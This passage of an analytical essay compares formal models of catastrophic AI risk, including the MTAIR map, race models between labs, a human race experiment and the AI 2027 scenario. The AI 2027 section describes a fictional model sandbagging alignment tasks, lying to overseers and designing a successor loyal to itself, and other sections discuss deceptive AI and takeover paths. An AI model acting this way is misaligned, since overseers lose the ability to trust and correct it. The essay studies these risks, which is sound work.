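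Rivals who react to each other are much harder to represent. A fault tree, like a Bayesian network, has no loops in which each lab's behaviour could affect the other's. Suppose that two labs are each building a superintelligence, that each has an independent 30% chance of doing so without containment, and that one uncontained system is enough for a catastrophe. An OR gate gives a risk of 51%. A new law then makes the first lab use containment that always works but delays the lab by a year. The risk now depends on how the second lab reacts, but the tree has the same structure whatever the reaction. If the second lab behaves as before, the risk falls to 30%. It might instead feel less hurried, and if its chance of skipping containment drops to 10%, so does the risk. Or it might see an opportunity to win outright, and if its chance of skipping containment rises to 60%, the risk is also 60%,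 higher than before the law.

Critch and Krueger warn that better methods for getting an AI to do what one person wants could make competing institutions more willing to deploy powerful systems, and so make a race worse. They give this warning in their discussion of the side effects of research, but their tree can't be used to calculate the result. Race models calculate it by solving for an equilibrium between the labs.

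## The Modeling Transformative AI Risks diagram and its successors

The two trees each organise one line of argument. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to fit most of the debate about catastrophic AI risk into a single network, including arguments that contradict each other. Its detailed map includes several choices by labs, governments and rival developers, but no expert probabilities. Two later efforts tried to make maps of this kind computable. In one, three researchers built a small model by hand around Carlsmith's premises. The other uses language models to turn published texts into networks.

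### A map of disagreements

MTAIR grew out of a diagram in Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), which sets out the beliefs that lead people to prefer one argument about AI risk to another. A box might contain the hypothesis that AI will improve suddenly, or that people would not see a catastrophic failure coming. Arrows lead from it to other hypotheses, to scenarios and to the kinds of research it would favour. The arrows represent evidence and loose connections rather than logical implications.

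The diagram leaves out how careful developers will be, as a commenter pointed out. Shah had argued elsewhere that AI researchers would fix safety problems properly, because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. The commenter expected many people to disagree, since institutions bear only part of the harm from extinction and may settle for superficial fixes. The diagram does include the approach of using feedback to correct course as AI develops, which requires developers to be both willing and able to correct their systems. Cottier agreed that developers' caution was "a real crux", a question on which people's conclusions depend, and that it would be good to expand the diagram in that direction.

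Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led MTAIR, a project to build a larger map, with initial funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, describes an attempt to map the main hypotheses and convert the map into software that could take probability estimates and help with planning and decisions. Experts would supply the estimates, and users could replace them with their own. The software would then repeatedly draw random values from these estimates to calculate the chance of each outcome.

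### From advanced AI to catastrophe

The central event in the map is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can, alone or together, perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people perform, or quickly learn to. HLMI ends up misaligned if nobody aligns it in advance and developers fail to correct it as they go. Correction is harder if the system deceives people or progress is very fast.

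On one path from there to catastrophe, a single project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, and either its HLMI or the people directing it have goals that lead to disaster. On another, nobody dominates the world, but humanity loses control to many AI systems. The diagram includes human choices in four places.

| Question in the map | Whose choice it represents | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
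| Do governing systems stop a project from amassing power? | Governments, other institutions and rival AI projects | If they succeed, no project gains a decisive advantage |
| Does the lead project pursue a decisive advantage? | The project's members, or the HLMI itself | A project that could dominate may decide not to |
| Are the members' aims acceptable? | The project's members | Bad aims can cause a catastrophe even with aligned HLMI |
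| Does competition push people out of the loop? | Companies, states and other competitors | A society that depends on AI may be unable to switch it off |

The map's question about governing systems puts laws, social norms and rival labs' AIs in one category, although they are very different ways to keep a project from taking over. If a reader gives this category a 60% chance of working, a legislator still can't tell how much a new law would raise that chance.

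The lead project's decision whether to pursue dominance and its members' aims matter most when the technical work has gone well. In an example with invented numbers, HLMI has a 40% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned HLMI seeks power 75% of the time. An aligned HLMI does what the project's members want. Half of the projects with an aligned HLMI direct it to pursue dominance, and one in ten of those projects has disastrous aims. For a project able to dominate the world, the risk is 30% from misaligned HLMI (0.4 × 0.75) and 3% from aligned HLMI (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1). If research cuts the chance of misalignment to 10%, these figures become 7.5% and 4.5%. The total risk falls from 33% to 12%, but the share due to the members' choices rises from about a tenth to more than a third.

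Other choices are harder to find because they affect a number that looks technical. MTAIR estimates how long a project would take to grow to more than half of the world economy without seizing anything or attacking anyone, and compares this with the project's lead over its rivals. A project that starts at 1% of the economy and doubles in size every three months, while everyone else stands still, passes half in about 20 months. A 24-month lead is long enough for this, but if the project spends six months of it on safety tests, the remaining 18 months are not. A reader who enters "18 months" as the lead has therefore made an assumption, perhaps without realising it, about how long the lab will delay for safety tests.

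Half the economy is meant as an upper limit on the advantage a project would need. MTAIR cites Hitler, who took control of Germany mostly by manipulating its political system rather than by outgrowing the economy. An HLMI that is good at manipulation might likewise need far fewer resources, and a six-month delay would then offer less protection.

If nobody gains a decisive advantage, competition becomes the main way people contribute to the danger. Companies may have strong incentives to take people out of the loop, and fast growth makes society more dependent on AI. Misaligned systems could then pursue slightly wrong goals until civilisation cannot recover, or they could take power together. MTAIR also includes a catastrophe without any technical misalignment, in which AI helps people get what they want but competition between people destroys most of what they value. An agreement to limit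 the competition might prevent that outcome, but better alignment would not.

### No decision nodes for labs or governments

All four questions in the table are chance nodes. MTAIR builds its map mainly from variables, which represent hypotheses or quantities, and modules, which contain smaller diagrams. It describes no decision node at which a lab or a government picks the option it prefers. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents the software as a possible aid to decisions, but the person deciding is outside the map. For instance, someone choosing a research strategy might want to know how its benefits change if computer hardware improves faster. ASI-PATH is also meant for an outside user, but its diagram includes that user's five options.

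The arrows in MTAIR also make it harder to test a policy. An arrow means that information about one thing should affect the estimate of another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, one arrow leads from an analogy with organisms, companies and states to the question of whether HLMI will seek influence. If companies turn out to seek influence less than people thought, a reader might lower the estimate for HLMI. But a law that made companies seek less influence would not affect HLMI. A user therefore has to work out which arrows are causal before testing a policy.

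Governance is also the least developed part of the map. The original plan had places for governance proposals alongside technical research, but none of the project's eight posts is about governance. The map does not include the possibility that humanity agrees never to build HLMI, which Cappelen and colleagues later made one of their four survival stories.

MTAIR covers technical research in much more detail. One approach, iterated distillation and amplification, trains AI systems with the help of people who are using earlier AI systems. In MTAIR it succeeds only if the research finishes before HLMI arrives, the resulting systems can compete with less safe ones, and the training objective is a good one. A widely recognised sign that HLMI is close, which the project calls a "fire alarm", can speed up the research. This part of the map leaves out the possibility that people would also respond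 to the alarm by slowing down and delaying HLMI.

The project's members were open about other limits:

- The logic is more black and white than they think is justified, both in how causes lead to outcomes and in how sharply it separates the outcomes.
- Nobody can recover from a temporary loss of control.
- The map has no worlds in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not.
- It stops at points of no return and does not model the catastrophe itself.
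- The section on safety research is unfinished, partly because it is unclear how many research programmes are supposed to reduce risk, or what partial success would achieve.

For representing choices, the map's most important omissions are probably recoveries and mixtures of aligned and misaligned systems. Without them, it cannot show a government regaining control of a failing system or using an aligned one to contain it.

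MTAIR also did not get as far as collecting expert probabilities. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that the team first had to find out whether experts meant the same thing by the same words. Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive are unhelpful if experts define HLMI differently or if some reject the concept. The team therefore asked people to sort cards with AI safety terms into groups, then discussed the reasons for each grouping. At the time of the post, the team had tried its methods only internally. The team also acknowledged that the map might be more valuable than any numbers added to it.

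### Carlsmith's premises in software

In 2023 Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander, working within MTAIR, built a model that did produce numbers. It runs in a web browser on Analytica, the decision-modelling software the project had used for its map. The model has about 150 elements and leaves out most of the original map. Its core calculation multiplies the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises.

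A user sets six sliders, one for each premise, and sees the running product change. The user can also load the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers and weight some more heavily than others. Carlsmith's own values give 5%. The reviewers' median is 9.15% in the model, but the median total for the eleven reviewers in the earlier table was 3.5%. The gap may be partly because the software shows no total for a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept the six-step breakdown.

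Martin, Chrisman and Englander hoped a shared model would help people with opposing views find where they disagree. Their precedent was a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, and California made it law.

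The AI model resembles the oil model in its assumptions but has no list of options. A user who thinks a licensing law would help has to guess how it would affect each premise and move the sliders accordingly. The software multiplies these guesses correctly but doesn't help the user make them, which is the difficult part of the policy question.

### When the experts disagree

Experts' answers to Carlsmith's questions vary widely. Martin, Chrisman and Englander represent this variation as "meta-uncertainty", a probability distribution over what an expert might answer. For each premise, they fit a curve to the log-odds of the reviewers' answers, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, which keeps every simulated answer between 0% and 100%. The software then draws an answer for each premise, multiplies the six answers and repeats this many times.

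Half of the simulated estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe are below 1%, and a tenth are above 15%. The median is far below the reviewers' 9.15%, probably because the software draws the six answers separately. It can combine a pessimist's 95% for one premise with a sceptic's 0.1% for another, and a single tiny number makes the whole product tiny. Real reviewers are more consistent. Soares and Kokotajlo, for example, gave high probabilities to every premise from 2 to 5.

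The low median is easy to misinterpret. As the software adds more meta-uncertainty to Carlsmith's values, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75%. A 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Froolow had used the same kind of calculation to argue that the risk is lower than Carlsmith thought. Martin, Chrisman and Englander call the apparent drop an illusion.

A two-step version shows why. If each step has a probability of 50%, the risk is 25%. If each step is instead equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the other, the product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is then 9%, but the average is still 25%. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety should use the average, because it includes the rare cases with a very high risk. If the steps are requirements for survival, the same numbers give a median chance of survival of 9%, so extra uncertainty looks dangerous instead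 of reassuring.

The average stays the same only if the two estimates are independent. For any two uncertain quantities *x* and *y*,

E[*xy*] = E[*x*]E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*),

where E means the average and cov, the covariance, is positive if the two tend to be high together. If both steps in the example are always 10% together or 90% together, the average risk is 41% rather than 25%. The model contains no estimate of covariance, although its builders think that the true value is probably not zero. For premises 4 and 5, which both depend on general competence, the covariance is probably positive, so extra uncertainty there would raise the average risk, and the increase would be real.

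### Outside views and the habit of sleepwalking

The 2023 model also uses outside views, which judge a prediction by how similar ones have turned out, because a detailed argument can be wrong even when each step looks sound. Its builders consider five comparisons: new species displacing old ones, past predictions of catastrophe, claims that one century is uniquely important, futurists' track record, and forecasts about supposedly transformative technologies. The user enters a number for how strongly these comparisons point to catastrophe and chooses how much to trust them relative to Carlsmith's premises.

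A user who gets 5% from the premises and 1% from the outside view, and who trusts the premises three times as much, ends up with a simple weighted average of 4%. Equal weights would give 3%. Participants in a later workshop on the model preferred equal weights, partly because financial markets had not reacted as though transformative AI were close. AI progress since then has made that reason much weaker.

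One consideration directly about human choice is "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. A warning that something will happen unless people act can easily turn into a forecast that it will happen. Martin, Chrisman and Englander point out that even the Cold War rivals avoided nuclear war.

Sleepwalk bias may well affect forecasts about labs and governments, but correcting for it through an outside view is risky. Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 already include the chance that people respond to warnings. A user who lowers the probabilities of those premises because governments are likely to act, and then discounts the total for sleepwalk bias, counts the same response twice. The correction also applies equally to every premise in the product, although the bias has little to do with whether APS systems are technically feasible.

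### What the workshop wanted to change

Fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme, discussed the model at a workshop and found several problems with how it treats deployment. They suggested splitting premise 3, which compares safe and unsafe systems, into two questions: how likely developers are to build a misaligned system, and how hard it is to build an aligned one. They also wanted the argument to be clearer about how detecting misalignment affects deployment. A hard alignment problem may lead mostly to delays and cancelled products if tests reveal the misalignment, but may lead to a release if they miss it. A single probability for premise 3 can't distinguish these cases, so premise 4 has to cover both.

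Aligned and misaligned systems may also exist at the same time. Premise 3 can be true in a world where careful developers have built aligned APS systems and reckless competitors have not, so anyone estimating premise 4 has to average over very different situations. The situations in this table come from the workshop, but the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Share of cases | Chance of over $1 trillion of damage |
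|---|---|---|
| Developers already use aligned APS systems for defence | 30% | 20% |
| Early warnings have led to a strong response without such systems | 30% | 30% |
| A misaligned system appears and improves too fast for any response | 10% | 95% |
| Progress is slower, but every APS system is misaligned | 30% | 90% |

The average is about 52%. If a regulation slowed only the careful developers, and so turned half of the worlds with aligned defenders into worlds where every system is misaligned, premise 4 would rise to 62%, even though the regulation had made no lab more reckless. In a model with one slider for premise 4, a user can enter the new number, but the model doesn't show that regulation might raise it.

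The participants also found the trillion-dollar threshold a poor fit for some takeovers. People might willingly give an apparently aligned system more and more authority, and it could gain resources by entirely legal means, so humanity could lose control without a trillion-dollar disaster. This is a serious gap in representing human choices, because voluntary delegation may be one of the more likely ways for companies and governments to lose control. It was also unclear whether money spent on defending against AI should count towards the trillion.

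Martin, Chrisman and Englander had suggested one possible remedy, a second model that starts from what survival requires, but they did not build it. It would adapt an existing argument with three requirements: technical alignment, good deployment decisions and coordination. The model would then represent deployment separately, and a user could compare the result with Carlsmith's.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour of labs and governments can be modelled mathematically. The economist Tyler Cowen had complained that nobody had produced a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. In the online discussion after the workshop, a defender of the MTAIR approach argued that explicit models suit technical questions, while political ones need other methods. Nobody has an equation for the chance of a war over Taiwan, so analysts run war games and consult experts. This division is reasonable,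 but it means the probabilities for human choices will still come from judgment, however sophisticated the software that uses them.

### Extracting a network from a text

Building these models by hand takes a long time. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, tries to speed the work up with language models. The thesis's second chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, notes that Carlsmith spent months developing the six-premise model and suggests that many other AI safety arguments contain a similar structure that nobody has yet extracted. Meyer's prototype, AMTAIR, produces a Bayesian network in several steps:

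1. A language model reads the document and writes out its claims and the connections between them in ArgDown, a notation for arguments. This version has no probabilities.
2. The user checks the map, and a program converts it into a table.
3. The program generates questions about the probabilities that the network needs.
4. A second extraction adds probabilities in a format called BayesDown.
5. The software builds the network and displays it as an interactive diagram.

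Separating the structure from the probabilities lets a user add a missing arrow before anyone assigns numbers. It also shows how many probabilities a network needs and how few of them most texts contain. For example, Carlsmith's full report discusses the decision to deploy at length, so a network made from it could have a separate node for deployment. Arrows might lead to that node from the system's usefulness, pressure from rivals and the lab's belief that the system is safe. If each of these is either high or low, the node needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and Carlsmith's final calculation includes none of them.

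A language model can supply the missing numbers, but these are guesses about what Carlsmith would have said, and they look the same as the numbers Carlsmith gave. Meyer discusses false precision as one of the main objections to the method. The problem is particularly serious for nodes about the choices of labs and governments, because authors often describe those choices only in words.

### Testing a deployment policy

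AMTAIR treats a policy as an intervention in the network, and Meyer's worked example covers deployment rules. To represent a complete ban, a user fixes the deployment node at "withhold" and removes the arrows leading into it. This improves on adjusting the probability of Carlsmith's premise 4 by hand, because the change can affect the rest of the network.

Most real rules are weaker than a ban. A licensing system changes how often labs deploy in particular circumstances, and the user has to specify which ones. Suppose a lab with a dangerous system is equally likely to notice the danger or miss it. It deploys 40% of the time if it notices and 90% if it doesn't, or 65% on average. Licensing might halve deployment among labs that know about the danger, because they would have to lie to the regulator, but have no effect on labs that are sincerely mistaken. The average would then fall only to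 55%. The network can compute the consequences of this change, but the estimate that licensing affects only one group has to come from outside it.

Meyer would also like to connect the network to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A market could keep updating the probability that a lab will deploy, but that probability would still be a forecast, not an estimate of the effect of a regulator's order.

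The method also inherits MTAIR's problem with arrows. One claim can support another without causing it. Carlsmith uses the slow response to climate change as evidence that people might deploy dangerous AI despite warnings. A language model could correctly record the climate claim as support for the claim about deployment, but if the program treated that link as a cause, the network would imply that cutting carbon emissions makes labs more careful. A person has to check for mistakes like this before using the network to compare policies.

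### How far to trust the extraction

Meyer tested the prototype on a textbook network in which rain and a sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet, and then on Carlsmith's report. The first test has a known correct answer, so it can reveal basic faults in the software, but passing it is little evidence that the prototype can handle a long philosophical report whose structure is open to interpretation. For Carlsmith's report, Meyer also had an earlier version from the MTAIR project for comparison. Meyer also looked at networks that people had extracted by hand, including one from a paper on near-term AI as a risk factor for existential catastrophe.

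Such comparisons measure agreement between readers more than accuracy. Meyer calls a single ground truth a "chimera" and accepts that careful readers can legitimately draw different networks from the same text. One reader might give a lab's fear of its rivals its own node, while another includes it in the incentive to deploy. Both networks could be faithful to Carlsmith, but only the first lets a user ask what would happen if an agreement between labs reduced that fear. The choice of nodes can therefore determine which policies a user can test, even if every reader agrees that the extraction is good.

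A network extracted faithfully from a text also lacks whatever the text leaves out. Carlsmith, for example, omits the option of using a model only inside the company that built it, so someone would have to add that option by hand and estimate how often labs would choose it.

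## Race models in which developers choose their level of safety

Fault trees and Bayesian networks take the probability that a lab will cut corners on safety as an input. A race model instead calculates how far each lab will cut corners, given what the lab wants, how strong its position is and what its rivals do. Carlsmith describes this kind of competition in words, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already expressed it in equations, and several later models build on that work.

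### Teams, scores and enmity

In the 2013 model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It has five ingredients:

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Safety level, *s*, is the team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
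- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each team's safety level is its best response to the levels the others have chosen. Teams might reach this equilibrium gradually, each dropping a few precautions because the others have.

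### The leader's choice

Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The follower has two options.

It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can overtake, but to do so it has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Since a team values its own safe success at 1, overtaking is worth almost *s* − Δ. The follower therefore overtakes if

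*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. To overtake, it would need a safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.2, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by letting the leader win and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

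| Risk of disaster | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Lead of 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Lead of 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The more capable team wins in every cell of the table, just as it would if both teams chose total safety. Both would be better off with total safety, but neither can bring it about alone. In the worked example, it would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 in equilibrium.

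The model can also be used to test a law, although Armstrong and colleagues don't do this. Suppose a regulator requires both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.6. Because the follower can't go below 0.6, the leader can raise its own level from 0.4 to 0.8 and still win, which cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. If the leader did no more than meet the 0.6 minimum, the risk would fall only to 40%. If the law binds only the leader, the follower wins with a safety level just under 0.4, and the risk stays at about 60%.

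### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have. They do this for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or each team knows every team's capability. They think the first case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

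The figures below come from their formulas. When *μ* is 2, the largest possible difference in skill between two teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. When *μ* is 0.5, dropping precautions can matter more than skill.

| Race | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
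| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk rises or stays the same as enmity grows, and it falls or stays the same as skill matters more. Adding teams raises the risk when no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and also when every team knows everyone's. When each team knows only its own skill, adding teams raises the risk if skill matters little but can lower it if skill matters a lot. For example, with enmity of 0.5 and *μ* of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

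Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when developers have no information. Public information is usually more dangerous than private information, but the last row of the table, where enmity is low and skill matters little, is an exception.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. States may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. The 2013 model is the extreme case because the slightest lead in score guarantees a win.

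### Models that allow a pause

Armstrong and colleagues assume that, at full enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose either to race to superintelligence or to pause and develop it safely. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, can be larger than the benefit of winning, which they set at 1.

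For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between these values, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, so the result depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. When one state is well ahead, there can also be an equilibrium in which it pauses and the weaker state races to catch up.

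Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and cite expert warnings and opinion polls as signs that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. That evidence is indirect, because the decision-makers themselves have to believe that *C* is high. Another model that treats acceleration as a strategic choice, from the research organisation RAND, suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

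In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they put more into speed. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that dropping out would not protect a firm from a disaster caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but when there are few firms it can also make development safer. Limiting computing power in such a market could therefore make development less safe.

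The race in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has no finish line. Two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. While the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can "pace", which means keeping level with safety knowledge.

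The equilibrium depends on the level of risk. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Suppose the risk per unit of time is constant whenever firms are ahead of safety. Permanent pacing is then impossible if the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and racing in all circumstances stops being an equilibrium if the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*. Between these limits, the firms may do either. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

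Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of the 2013 paper's. If firms can hide their progress until they deploy a system, pacing is harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The conclusions differ mainly because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much they cut corners. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep choosing, so they can also punish a rival for speeding up, but only if they can see it happen. This model is probably the better guide for labs trying to keep an agreement, and it gives those labs a reason to let outside evaluators see their unreleased systems.

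### An experiment with 340 people

Few studies have tested how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

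The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback.

Races under these rules last nine rounds on average. In a race of that length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 units if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypothesis. Participants' general attitudes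 to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

The main findings come from exploratory analysis done after these hypotheses failed. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have had about a 43% chance if they were one step further ahead. This result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out the participant's first choice (*p* = 0.113). After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely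 to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore better supports the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking than the idea that falling behind causes it, although the evidence for copying is also only a correlation.

This gives race models some support, since players did respond to each other. But the models also assume that players respond to the size of the danger, and in the experiment a much larger danger had little effect. The experiment also differs from an AI race because a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model is equally bad for every team.

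Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the average rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The models also differed in how they reacted to their rivals and to their position in the race. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Simulations that use language models to represent rival labs could therefore give very different results depending on the model chosen.

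### Payoffs, rational players and the finish line

A race model can show how a law or an agreement would change everyone's behaviour, which a model with fixed probabilities cannot. Forecasting with a race model requires values for enmity, the cost of disaster and the speed gained by reducing safety, which nobody has measured for real labs. In the worked example, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 60% to 80%. The direction of a predicted effect is therefore usually more trustworthy than its size.

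The players are also simpler than real organisations. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor, but point out that a government facing an election may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. Their model and the 2013 model both end the race when one player succeeds. In practice, the loser might still build its own system, and a disaster could happen later even if the winner's system was safe.

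Finally, every team in the 2013 model knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is. The model therefore covers labs that knowingly take risks, but not labs that release a dangerous system because their tests were poor. Such mistakes could also make rivals less careful. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, suppose the follower overestimates its own safety level by 0.1, and the leader knows this. Overtaking now looks more attractive to the follower, so the leader has to cut its safety level from 0.4 to 0.2 to stay ahead. This raises the risk of disaster from 60% to 80%.

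## AI 2027: one committee vote and two endings

A race model calculates what each lab will do from its position and goals. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is instead a story about the next few years that follows both outcomes of one decision. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report, wrote it with three others for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group.

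### The vote of October 2027

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain leads the race to automate AI research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, and by September the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. By then, OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human.

The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as though the model had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. The researchers want to shelve Agent-4 and have its predecessor, Agent-3, design a more transparent system. Company leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause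 could give China the lead.

In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and foreign governments, including China's, call for a pause. The White House also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, so it sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which they consider extreme. The chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and monitoring.

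AI 2027 splits into two endings at a committee vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and humanity eventually goes extinct. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humanity survives in a world whose most powerful AI answers to a committee of ten to twenty people. Either decision would be reversed if two members of the majority changed their votes. In Carlsmith's terms, this is a decision about deployment, even though Agent-4 has no customers, because the company already relies on it for research and cybersecurity.

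AI 2027 does not identify any difference in circumstances that would explain the two votes. In the slowdown ending, the committee members respond to public pressure and their own fear of misalignment, but the same pressure and evidence exist in the race ending. A reader can't tell whether a stronger memo, different officials or a longer lead over China would have changed the result. AI Futures Project's *Summary* calls the evidence "speculative but frightening" and adds that the decision-makers would lose a lot of power by slowing down. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, the same lead and enmity always give the same level of safety, so a modeller can see what would have to change to get a different result.

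### Later choices told as events

Labs and governments face many more choices after the vote, and the text settles each of them in a few sentences.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself | OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, catches it lying and shuts it down |
| Other US labs | No consolidation | The President effectively closes five rival projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50% |
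| A slowdown treaty | China offers major concessions for a pause, and the President refuses | Diplomats discuss several options and nothing happens; the US tightens export controls |
| Use of advanced AI | Both countries put it in charge of weapons and factories | Both countries do the same, after the President rejects a compromise with China |
| The final deal | In 2029 the two countries adopt a joint AI, which secretly serves the misaligned AIs that designed it | In 2028 an aligned American AI makes a secret bargain with a misaligned Chinese one |
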